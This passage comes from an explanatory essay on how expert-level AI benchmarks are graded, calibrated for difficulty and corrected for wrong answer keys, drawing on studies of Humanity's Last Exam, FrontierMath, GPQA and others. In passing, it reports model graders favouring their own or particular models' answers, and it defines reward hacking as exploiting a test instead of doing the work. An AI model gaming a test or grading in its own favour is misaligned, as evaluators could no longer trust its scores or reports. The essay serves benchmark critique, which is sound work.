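Gemini 3 Pro ranked third with one grader and first with the other. Its scores from the two graders differed by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12 points on the hardest quarter.

Two mathematicians checked 100 of the 338 disagreements over GPT-5's answers. Excluding cases with defective problems or keys, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of those checked. For instance, it failed to match (3 + √93)/6 with the equal expression 1/2 + √93/6. In a harder case, GPT-5 mini correctly accepted the formula ⌈n(n+1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number, when the key was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) over i from 1 to n. The equality isn't obvious, but it's easy to check for small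 n. For n = 4, both expressions give 7.

GPT-5's scores under the two graders, GPT-5 mini and Omni-Judge, are only a point apart, yet the graders disagreed on 8% of its answers. GPT-5 mini alone must have accepted roughly 190 answers, and Omni-Judge alone roughly 150. Since Omni-Judge was nearly always wrong when they disagreed, it must have accepted many wrong answers as well as rejecting right ones. These errors largely cancelled out, so comparing average scores would not have revealed them.

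The mathematicians checked only answers on which the graders disagreed, so they missed answers that both graders misjudged in the same way. They also sampled only GPT-5's answers, although the graders' scores differed much more for Gemini.

### Proofs and long derivations

Comparing final answers doesn't work for proofs, yet Omni-MATH contains 115 proof problems with keys such as "Proven: such a circle S exists". GPT-5 answered the problem with that key by giving "True" and a proof. Omni-Judge marked the response wrong because "True" didn't match the key, and it didn't evaluate the proof.

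A proof in a formal language such as Lean avoids this difficulty, because a computer checks every step. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and ARB's problems and solutions are in ordinary mathematical prose.

Scores on ARB's proof problems depend heavily on partial credit. GPT-4 scored 5% when only complete proofs counted, and 16% when a response earned half a mark for solving at least half of the parts.

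Sawada and colleagues tried to automate partial credit with rubrics that a model wrote.

1. People wrote a few sample rubrics by hand.
2. GPT-4 received these samples, a new problem and its reference solution, and wrote a rubric worth 10 points.
3. GPT-4 then compared a response with the rubric step by step and awarded points.

One example problem is to find the area of the largest triangle inscribed in an ellipse with semiaxes a and b. In the reference solution, each corner is written as (a cos t, b sin t), so the triangle's area is ab times the area of a matching triangle in a circle of radius 1. The largest triangle in that circle is equilateral, with area 3√3/4, so the answer is 3√3ab/4. GPT-4's rubric gave two points each for writing the corners this way, setting up the area formula, making the connection to the circle, identifying the equilateral triangle, and finding the final area.

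GPT-4's response began with the correct corners but wrote a² where the area formula needs ab. It assumed that three sine terms could all equal 1 at once, which is impossible for a triangle, and got 3a²/2. Finally, it made an unjustified comparison with the area of the ellipse and got 3πa³b/2.

That can't be right. When a = b = 1, the ellipse is a circle with area π ≈ 3.14, but the formula gives a triangle with an area of about 4.71. The largest triangle has an area of about 1.30.

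As grader, GPT-4 gave the response 4 out of 10, with two points for the corners and two for the equilateral triangle. The triangle points were generous, because the response claimed that the largest triangle in the *ellipse* is equilateral, which is true only if the ellipse is a circle. GPT-4 also withheld the points for the area formula because the response used the "Shoelace Theorem" instead of a determinant, but the two are the same formula, and the actual mistake was the a². The total is reasonable for a response with one good idea, but the reasons for it are unreliable.

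To test the method more broadly, Sawada and colleagues rated the rubrics, then marked GPT-4's solutions with them and compared the marks with GPT-4's.

| | Symbolic physics | Symbolic mathematics | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well the rubric covered the solution (out of 5) | 4.42 | 4.26 | 3.94 |
| Average mark from people (out of 10) | 5.00 | 3.13 | 2.65 |
| Average mark from GPT-4 (out of 10) | 5.05 | 3.37 | 3.8 |
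| Correlation between the marks | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Solutions with undeserved credit | 27% | 18% | 40% |
| Solutions with too little credit | 11% | 12% | 5% |

The correlations are high, but correlation ignores constant differences, so it would be perfect even if GPT-4 had added two points to every human mark. On proofs, GPT-4's average was 1.15 points too high, which is over 40% of the human average. It mostly erred by giving partial credit to attempts that had nothing to do with the rubric and deserved zero. With only 19 proofs, a correlation of 0.82 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.93.

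GPT-4 might grade less well elsewhere than it did in this test, for two reasons. First, the human graders used GPT-4's rubrics, so a bad rubric would have misled them and GPT-4 in the same way. Second, GPT-4 in 2023 rarely found correct solutions that differed from the reference. A stronger model might do so often, and a rubric built from one solution could then mark those correct solutions down. Sawada and colleagues concluded that the method wasn't ready to replace human graders, although the rubrics made human grading much faster.

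### Rubrics written by experts

Later benchmarks mostly still use a model to grade answers but have experts write the rubrics. One reason is that a model may write rubrics that favor its own answers. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) cites the example of DeepResearch Bench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers, then scored over 97% of the maximum, far ahead of the other models.

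Rubrics are especially useful in law, where a good answer may be a page of advice. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance. Each task has 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria with weights from −10 to 10. A negative criterion describes a fault, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. A response's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. If the weights are 10, 6, 4 and −5, a response that meets the first two criteria and commits the fault scores (10 + 6 − 5) / 20 = 0.55.

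The best models scored 0.50 in law and 0.51 in finance, but 0.37 and 0.39 on the tasks hardest for models. They often made wrong legal or financial judgments, or reached the right conclusion through incomplete reasoning, which a bar-exam item wouldn't reveal.

PRBench's grader, o4-mini, agreed with experts about as much as the experts agreed with each other. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60 between o4-mini and the experts and 0.59 between two experts. A κ of 0.59 means that the experts, who were lawyers and finance professionals, often disagreed about whether a response met a criterion, even though the criteria were supposed to be objective. Small differences between models' scores on such a test therefore deserve little weight.

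Agreement was much higher in ProfBench, which has 80 report-length tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Annotators with the same expertise reached a κ of 0.91. Many of its criteria concern whether a report states a particular fact or result, which is easier to judge than whether legal advice is sound. GPT-5 scored highest, at 65.9%.

ProfBench also checks whether a grader favours particular models. For each of three models, it takes the percentage of criteria that the grader marks as met and subtracts the percentage that people mark as met. The bias is the highest of the three results minus the lowest. For example, if the highest is +3 points for OpenAI's o3 and the lowest is −1 point for Grok 4, the bias is 4 points. Bias matters more than general leniency when comparing models, because leniency raises every score. Letting graders reason for longer usually improved their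 agreement with people but also tended to increase their bias, often in favour of o3.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) used 10-point rubrics to grade 60 research problems in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts wrote the rubrics, GPT-5 applied them, and a response needed at least 7 points to count as a success. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 25% of these problems, compared with 77% of the benchmark's olympiad-style problems, which have short answers.

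The pass mark accounts for an unknown part of that gap. A model that earned 6 points on every problem would have an average of 60% and a success rate of zero. Publishing average points as well would show whether a model usually fails narrowly or completely. GPT-5 was both the grader and one of the models tested, so it graded its own answers. Its success rate equalled that of the newer GPT-5.2, and a test like ProfBench's could show whether grading bias contributed to that result.

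Rubrics have since been used to grade whole research projects. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) combines task-specific rubrics written by physicists with general rubrics that cover, for example, made-up claims, whether results were checked, and reward hacking (exploiting the test to get a high score instead of doing the work).

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Rubrics take so much expert time that most benchmarks grade only the final answer. This can give models undeserved credit. On ARB's symbolic physics problems in 2023, fewer than half of GPT-4's right answers came with sound reasoning.

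The problem appears much smaller with recent models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 step-by-step solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

| Final answer | Reasoning | Solutions |
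|---|---|---|
| Right | No error found | 130 |
| Right | Contains an error | 24 |
| Wrong | Contains an error | 83 |

About 16% of the right answers came from solutions that contained an error, but most of these errors were harmless. In eight solutions, the model made the error while exploring an idea or later corrected it. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't affect the answer.

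Only two right answers had no valid argument behind them. One question asked how many eigenvalues of a certain system lie below 14. The model treated two of them as equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85. Both are below 14, so the count was still right. The other question asked, in part, whether the last of three quantities in a violin model goes up or down when a mute is added. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls, but the quantity was a resonance frequency, which also falls.

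On these questions, grading only the final answer gave undeserved credit to 2 of 154 right answers, or about 1%. The questions required exact answers, which are hard to get by luck. Multiple-choice questions would probably give undeserved credit more often.

Yeadon and colleagues also tested whether model graders can find errors in reasoning, and whether an answer key helps. Eight models read the solutions with and without the key. The key raised their error detection rate by 30 percentage points for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. For solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, the estimated change was a fall of 8 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Much of the apparent gain in finding reasoning errors therefore came from checking the final answer.

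An incorrect answer key can corrupt the grading of a solution's reasoning as well as its answer. When seven of the graders were given a false key that matched a solution's wrong answer, the share of these solutions in which they reported an error was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. When the false key contradicted a sound solution, the share they marked as faulty rose by 58 points. In most of these additional cases, they blamed a specific, correct step in the middle of the solution.

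For short answers, the grader needs the answer key, as the answer-matching results show. For reasoning, it is safer to have the grader judge the argument before it is given the key, and to record that judgment separately. Even then, people should check a sample, because without the key the graders identified the first false step in only 26% of the faulty solutions. Experts find this hard too. In a pilot study, pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on where it first went wrong.

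## Setting the difficulty

Even with perfect grading, a test can't compare models if they all solve almost every item or almost none. Its builder therefore has to choose a level of difficulty, but "difficult" can mean several things. An item may be called difficult because it comes from an advanced exam, because experts solve it while other capable people fail, because current models fail it, or because its author expects it to take many hours. An item can be difficult in one of these senses and easy in another.

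### By the label on the exam

ARB assumes that a problem is about as hard as the exam it comes from. Checking an exam's level takes little work, since a benchmark builder only has to look up who takes the exam and at what stage of their training.

An exam's label can mislead. The MCAT is a medical exam, but people take it before medical school, so it can require no more than college science. Labels are also a poor guide to the difficulty of single items. ARB's beta-decay problem comes from a series of PhD qualifying questions, yet it needs only first-year physics.

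Builders can check a difficulty label by giving the problems to the people it describes. *FATE* (2025), a series of algebra benchmarks at several levels, reports a trial in which PhD students and postdocs in algebra each had two and a half hours for five problems. They solved 73% of the problems from the FATE-H set and 21% of those from the harder FATE-X. The label "hard for an algebraist" could describe either set, so it would not show how much harder FATE-X was for the same kind of solver.

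### By who can solve it

GPQA defines difficulty by how much better experts do on a question than skilled people from other fields. Two experts in the question writer's field answered each question, one before the writer revised it and one after. Three skilled people from other fields also tried it, with unrestricted use of the web. Across all the questions collected, the experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, while the non-experts chose it 34% of the time, only nine points above random guessing.

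The experts chose the writers' answers 65% of the time, and in a quarter of the other cases the expert later described making a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to about 74% (65 + 0.25 × 35). In the remaining 26%, the expert may have failed a good question or the question may have been defective.

GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that most developers report, used a stricter rule. Either both experts answered the question correctly, or one did and the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake. At least two of the three outsiders also had to get it wrong.

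Three outsiders' answers are weak evidence of how hard a single question is. If each outsider has a 50% chance of solving a question, there is also a 50% chance that at most one of the three succeeds and the question is kept. If outsiders can only guess, two or more of them will still be right 16% of the time, and the rule will reject a question that should have been kept. The rule makes the set as a whole harder for outsiders, but it doesn't guarantee that every question is hard for them.

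An expert's success does not prove that a question requires the intended work. One expert who missed a GPQA question on quantum computing wrote afterwards that a solver could have eliminated the wrong options by checking which ones met certain general conditions.

Comparing experts with outsiders does not show how hard a question about an obscure fact is for a model. If the answer appears only in a few specialist papers, experts may know it while outsiders search for half an hour and fail to find it. A model trained on those papers may also recall it. The gap between experts and outsiders measures how specialised the question is, but models have specialist knowledge in far more fields than any person.

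Problems that people find easy can also be hard for models. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues kept 136 starting problems that people solved in a median time of one minute, using only pen and paper. None of them would count as difficult by GPQA's standard, but the benchmark exists because models do not solve such problems reliably.

### By what models fail

Phan and colleagues used language models to screen questions for difficulty in Humanity's Last Exam. Before a contributor could submit a question, the platform tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. It also tested text-only questions on o1-mini and o1-preview. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, every model had to get a short-answer question wrong, while one model could get a multiple-choice question right.

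The exception allows for lucky guesses. If six models guess at random among five options, there is only a 26% chance that all of them miss, and a 66% chance that at most one is right.

Phan and colleagues reported these scores on the finished exam in early 2025.

| Model | Used as a filter | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
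| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

The *Nature* paper calls these low scores "partially by design". Half of the models in the table scored below 4.8%, the highest average score a program could get by guessing on the multiple-choice questions and leaving the rest blank. Those questions make up 24% of the exam and have at least five options each.

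The filter models scored above zero because a model's answers vary from run to run. Epoch AI measured this variation on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 85 of 290 problems in an average run and 101 in at least one of two runs. If a builder had used one run of GPT-5 as the filter, 205 problems would have remained, and GPT-5 would have solved about 16 of them, or 8%, on its next run. Over 32 runs, it solved 134 problems at least once, so about a quarter of the problems that one run marked as too hard were within its reach.

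A single failure is thus a noisy sign of difficulty. Models also fail questions for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key, and keeping only the questions that models fail increases the share of these flawed questions in the final set (see "Wrong answer keys and ill-posed problems").

### The case against filtering

The fullest argument against this method predates these exams. Bowman and Dahl (2021) made it in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, which discusses tests of everyday language whose builders had begun collecting examples that fooled a chosen model. They call this practice adversarial filtering and argue that collecting current models' failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark.

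Part of the problem is that the selection itself produces the low score. Bowman and Dahl point out that any model that makes mistakes would score zero on a test made up only of questions it got wrong, whether it had failed half of the original questions or one in a thousand.

Filtering is also unfair between models. Suppose that models A and B each solve 600 of 1,000 candidate items, but not the same 600.

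| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves | 450 | 150 |
| A fails | 150 | 250 |

A builder who filters against A keeps the 400 items in the bottom row. If both models repeat their earlier answers, A scores 0% and B scores 150/400, or 37.5%. Filtering against B would reverse the result. The models are equally able, and their scores differ only because the builder filtered against one and not the other.

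The size of the gap depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap. If A and B failed exactly the same items, both would score zero. If their mistakes were independent, B would solve 60% of the items that A failed, the same as its score on the full set.

This gives developers a bad incentive. A new model can top the leaderboard without making fewer mistakes than the filter model, as long as it makes different ones. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could do this deliberately by avoiding the data the filter model was trained on.

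Models seem to solve many of the same problems. When Epoch AI pooled six groups of runs from several developers' models on FrontierMath, it found 165 problems that at least one run had solved, and 140 of those were solved in two or more groups. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the pool with web search, solved 14 of the other 25. The unfairness is therefore probably modest between similar models, and larger when one of them has tools or training that the filter models lacked. The launch scores for Humanity's Last Exam don't settle whether being a filter lowered a model's score. o3-mini, which wasn't a filter, beat o1, which was, by five points. But o1 beat two other models that weren't filters, and o3-mini's score covers only the text questions.

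Bowman and Dahl's last objection is that a filter removes whatever the filter model already does well, even if those skills are essential to the task, and leaves a narrower set built around the model's weaknesses. The filter also can't distinguish a deep problem from an odd one. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail. Another asks for the number of "natural cotransformations" between two functors in higher category theory. The models failed both, but the hummingbird question mainly requires an obscure anatomical fact.

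The instructions for contributors have a somewhat similar effect. They allow questions about trivia and local customs, and contributors are encouraged to change details such as the number of options when a model reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. This is a sensible way to remove lucky guesses, but it also lets contributors adjust a question until the models fail, without making the subject matter any deeper. The organisers counteracted this by emphasising mathematics, which makes up 41% of the exam.

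### Why builders filter anyway

But an unfiltered test may be saturated on the day it appears. Bowman and Dahl themselves report that when SuperGLUE's organisers invited researchers to submit tasks in 2019, the organisers had to exclude the large majority from the leaderboard because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowd workers on them. Later models effectively saturated the eight tasks on which BERT had done poorly.

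Humanity's Last Exam would have had the same problem if it hadn't screened questions against models, since fewer than a fifth of contributors' attempts passed the screening. Some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, and a failed attempt doesn't mean that every model answered correctly. Still, an exam made from contributors' first ideas would have left the models of 2024 much less room to improve.

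ARB, which used no filter, supports both sides. GPT-4 found its multiple-choice items fairly easy from the start, but in 2023 a benchmark builder could still find problems that were hard for models by choosing long derivations. That method works less well now that the best models solve most of the research-level physics problems in CritPt. A filter looks more attractive as it becomes harder for experts to predict which problems models will fail.

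Bowman and Dahl want tests that are much harder or much larger, because detecting small differences between highly accurate models takes a lot of data. They also accept a different use of adversarial questions, in which researchers treat every model the same way and compare how hard it is to find valid questions that each one gets wrong. If writers need 20 attempts to find such a question for one model and five for another, the number of attempts is a measure of ability.

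SuperGLUE's organisers filtered whole tasks, which does less damage than filtering single items. BERT's score on a task that survived still showed how often it failed on that kind of problem, because the task kept its easy examples. Item-by-item filtering destroys that information, but a builder can recover it by keeping a random sample of the rejected items. If the filter kept a share k of the candidates, and a new model scores s on the kept items and e on the rejected ones, its accuracy on the whole pool is

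ks + (1 − k)e

With k = 20%, s = 30% and e = 95%, the model would solve 82% of the original questions. Both scores are correct, but a reader who sees only the 30% would greatly overestimate how often the model fails on questions of this type.

For a test meant to compare models, filtering seems defensible if the builder filters with models that nobody will want to rank later, runs each of them several times, and marks their scores separately if they appear at all. Humanity's Last Exam named its filter models, so readers can at least separate those scores themselves.

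The distortion also fades as models improve. In early 2025, "Humanity's Last Exam" called it plausible that models would exceed 50% on its questions by the end of that year. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 64.5% on the exam with tools. The failures of GPT-4o and o1 matter much less for a model so far ahead of them, and the questions behave more like an ordinary hard exam.

### By the author's estimate

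Epoch AI's FrontierMath bases its difficulty levels on mathematicians' judgment. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to exploratory problems suited to an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest take several days.

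Estimates of how long a specialist would need come closer to what people usually mean by depth. Every model might fail a question about a hummingbird's tendons, but no question writer would say it takes a specialist three days. The estimates also treat models equally, since they are based on human time.

Researchers can test difficulty ratings by checking whether solvers succeed less often on the higher tiers. In October 2025, Epoch AI found that they did. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rated the problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and his ratings also fitted the results of AI systems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* explains that the five problems AI systems solved were no harder than ones they could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved.

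An author's estimate of a problem's difficulty fails when the solver can find a shortcut that the author doesn't know about. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model had apparently found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. The estimate was wrong for a solver who could find the preprint, even if it was right for a mathematician who had to do all the work.

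Three months later, the tiers no longer separated problems by difficulty for the best model. GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 38% on Tier 4. On the corrected version of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Tier 4 has only 41 private problems, so its score has a standard error of about 5 points, which could hide a small gap but not one as large as the difference between graduate exercises and research projects.

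Authors are even worse at predicting when models will solve their problems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best models solved under 2% of FrontierMath when it appeared in late 2024. Scientific American took this as proof that those models "lacked the ability to reason". *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a mathematical retrospective, recalls a feeling that models would stay below 5% for years, but they reached 10–25% within months.

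For Tier 4, Epoch AI suggested that some problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reported that an agent system with no limit on its computation had solved 23 of 48 problems, nearly half the tier. A few of the others may still take decades. Before running any model, a builder should record how many hours a person needs to solve each item, but those hours don't predict how long the item will remain useful.

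### Human baselines

Any of these difficulty levels is easier to interpret when readers know how people score on the same items. A human baseline is the score of a specific group of people under specific conditions, and changing the group or the conditions can change the score a great deal.

Epoch AI measured a human baseline for FrontierMath at a competition in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in March 2025. About 40 people took part in eight teams of four or five. Some were exceptional mathematics undergraduates, and others had a PhD or were working towards one. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. Participants could use the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. The top three teams won $1,000, $800 and $400, and other participants received $150 each.

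The average team solved 19% of the problems, with most teams between 13% and 26%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium setting, solved five problems (22%), all of them among the eight (35%) that at least one team had solved.

The model scored above the human team average but below the combined human figure, and either could serve as the baseline. The team average is probably too low as a measure of expertise, since no team had specialists in all four advanced fields (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory). The combined figure is too generous, because people had eight attempts at each problem and the model had one. Epoch AI estimated the human baseline for this set of problems at between 20% and 30%.

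Lack of time limited the human teams more than lack of expertise. A team of four or five had 18 to 22 person-hours for 23 problems, or a little under one person-hour per problem. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. The model needed only 5 to 20 minutes per problem, so the time limit affected people much more, and they would probably have scored higher with another day.

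The scoring may have mattered too. Teams earned two points for an advanced problem, one for a general problem, and an extra point for each field in which they solved at least one problem. This encouraged them to attempt hard problems in different fields, which is a reasonable way to collect information about several fields but doesn't maximize the number of problems solved.

Extending the result to the whole benchmark is harder, because Tier 3 problems made up 70% of the competition but only 40% of the full set. Reweighting the tiers raises the team average to about 30% and the combined figure to 52%, and Epoch AI settled on a human baseline of 30–50%. But the same reweighting gives o4-mini about 37%, nearly double the 19% it scored on the full benchmark. That is the only score researchers can check, so the reweighting isn't a sound basis for the human range. The competition supports the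 narrower conclusion that o4-mini and a typical team did about equally well on these 23 problems in one afternoon.

The following table sets this baseline beside the others in this section.

| Baseline | People | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, experts | Two per question, from the same field | Paid, with bonuses | 65% |
| GPQA, outsiders | Three per question, from other fields | Paid, with bonuses; web; over 35 minutes on average | 34% |
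| FrontierMath | Eight teams of four or five | 4.5 hours for 23 problems; web and code; prizes | 19% |
| FATE-H and FATE-X | PhD students and postdocs in algebra | 2.5 hours for five problems | 73% and 21% |
| Humanity's First Exam | Four per problem, excluding its author and reviewers | No time limit; pen and paper only | 91% |

The last score needs correcting because the people tested also determined which problems were kept. Kelly and colleagues first tested people on 315 candidate problems, where individuals were right 80.3% of the time. They then removed every problem that fewer than three of four people had solved. On the final 136 problems, the same people's accuracy was 90.8%, and the rule guaranteed at least 75%. Selecting problems this way raises the human score, just as filtering against models lowers the model's score, so new participants would probably score somewhat below 90.8%.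 A fair expert score on GPQA Diamond likewise requires experts whose answers played no part in choosing the questions.

In other respects, this baseline is worth copying. The raters worked without tools, as the models did, and logged their times. An independent reviewer then checked each wrong answer to see whether the rater had made a mistake or the problem was defective. GPQA's figures only partly separate these two causes.

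Most benchmark papers report little about human performance. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited the reports of 101 benchmarks that test models on images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated how long people had to answer.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report how many people took part in the human baseline, what qualifications they had and how they were recruited. Developers should also describe the resources participants could use and any differences between the human test and the model's test. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

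No single person is an expert in every field that a broad test covers. A physicist who took all of ARB would do badly on the law items, so one person's total score would be of little use as an expert baseline. The problem is worse for Humanity's Last Exam, which covers more than a hundred subjects. Its *Nature* paper describes a marked gap between models and "the expert human frontier", but that frontier is a composite of nearly a thousand contributors, each answering questions in their own specialty. For a test like ARB, a separate baseline for each field would be more useful, with lawyers answering the law items and physicists answering the physics items, and with the same time limits and tools in each field wherever possible.

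## Wrong answer keys and ill-posed problems

When a model gets an expert-level item wrong, the item itself may be flawed. Researchers who audited such tests found defects in about a fifth to more than half of the items, depending on the test.

### What counts as a valid item

An item is valid if it is well posed and its answer key is correct. A problem is well posed if its statement gives a trained solver everything needed to reach a single answer, even if that answer can be written in several ways. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a corrected edition of Humanity's Last Exam, allows a statement to leave out an assumption that is standard in its field. In their physics audit, Ansari and colleagues similarly count a missing assumption as a defect only if the answer depends on it and the reader can't infer it.

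Their audit found clear examples of each kind of defect. One item asks for an electron's time of flight and offers 330, 66 and 33 nanoseconds, but gives no distance or speed. Another asks whether a particle on a damped spring can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner with resistance below a certain value r₀ than with resistance equal to r₀. The keyed answer is no, which is right if "return" means settling without overshooting, but a lightly damped particle can reach the equilibrium position sooner and then swing past it.

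The clearest wrong answer key is for a question from Humanity's Last Exam. An observer sees four stars, with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135° to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄) for the second observer, where θᵢⱼ is the angle between stars i and j.

In relativity, if light from two stars arrives with energies E₁ and E₂, all observers agree on the value of E₁E₂(1 − cos θ₁₂). They therefore also agree on

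R = [(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃)] / [(1 − cos θ₃₄)(1 − cos θ₁₂)]

because all four energies appear once above the line and once below it, and cancel. For the first observer all the angles are equal, so R = 1. For the second, 1 − cos θ₁₂ = 1 and 1 − cos θ₂₃ = 1 + 1/√2. The ratio is therefore 1 / (1 + 1/√2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59.

The answer key was −√2. According to the auditor, the question's author got the algebra right but made a mistake in the final arithmetic. A reviewer could have caught the error without solving the problem, since a cosine is never more than 1 and the ratio can't be negative.

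### Why hard tests collect bad items

Individual authors rarely make errors like this, but filtering against models raises the share of items that contain them. Suppose a builder has 1,000 candidate items, 50 of which have wrong keys, and keeps only those that a model fails. The filter removes correctly keyed items that the model solves, but it keeps wrongly keyed items that the model solves because the correct answer doesn't match the key.

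| Model's accuracy on sound items | Sound items kept | Wrong keys kept | Share of kept items with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |

In general, if a share e of the candidates have wrong keys and the model solves a share p of the sound ones, the share of bad items after filtering is

e / [e + (1 − e)(1 − p)]

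This assumes that the model never matches a wrong key. If it matched one wrong key in ten, 45 bad items would remain instead of 50, and the 21% would become 19%.

The formula suggests that a low error rate among contributors can produce a high error rate in a filtered exam. Roughly 19% of the attempts to write a question for Humanity's Last Exam got past the models. If every attempt with a wrong key got through, then wrong keys in just 3.3% of the attempts would make up 18% of the submissions. This is only a rough guide, since reviewers later rejected most of the submissions.

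ARB didn't filter its problems, so if 5% of the answers in its source books were wrong, about 5% of its answer keys would be too. Wrong keys also complicate the study of a strong model's failures. If a model solved 95% of the sound items on an unfiltered test with 5% wrong keys, about half of its apparent failures would come from the keys.

### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tested its agents on the exam's chemistry and biology questions and noticed official answers that looked wrong. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), it reported that published research contradicted the answer keys for 29 ± 3.7% of the text-only items in those fields. A sample of about 150 items would give a standard error of 3.7 points.

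The exam's organisers revised their paper in response and reported an error rate of 18% from their own check. The gap between 18% and 29% probably reflects different standards as well as different samples, because a paper that contradicts a key doesn't prove the key wrong. One disputed item asks what snakeflies have been recorded eating, and its options include New Zealand species. One objection was that no snakefly has ever been found in New Zealand. But the *Encyclopedia of Insects* says that snakeflies were introduced there in the late 19th or early 20th century and failed to establish themselves, so a feeding record from there is possible.

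Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 public items. Outside experts judged each problem statement, answer and worked solution, and several models attempted each question eight times. Internal reviewers then judged an item sound only if they had positive evidence that both the statement and the answer were right. For items that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction, models suggested others, and a final reviewer chose or combined them.

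They passed 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which graders never use, and others fixed notation, so not all 1,143 repaired items had wrong answers. The scores they report give a better idea of how many repairs mattered. The right-hand columns below cover only text items whose problem statement or answer changed.

| Model | All text items, before | After | Revised items, before | After |
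|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the revised items and 10 points overall. If its score on the other items stayed the same, the revised items must make up 10/38, or about 26%, of the text questions. The same calculation gives nearly the same figure for most of the other models. This estimate lies between the organisers' 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, although it covers all fields and includes some cosmetic changes.

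After the corrections, every model also scored higher on the revised items than on the exam as a whole, as the selection calculation predicts. Some of these questions were in the exam only because their keys were wrong, and with the right keys the filter would have rejected them as too easy.

The corrections raised scores without changing the models' ranking. Alibaba's Qwen gained about as much as its competitors, so there is no sign that the revisions favoured it.

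After accepting some physics answers as sound, Zhai and colleagues could not determine whether roughly two-thirds of the rest were correct. Ansari and colleagues reached firmer and worse conclusions. They reviewed fewer than half of the exam's 202 text-only physics questions, yet judged 86 defective, or 43% of all 202.

### Whose error was it?

Ansari and colleagues audited six physics benchmarks and gave each case one of three labels. In a model error, the item is valid and the model is wrong. In a grader error, the grader rejects a correct answer, usually because its form differs from the key's. In a benchmark error, the problem or its key is defective.

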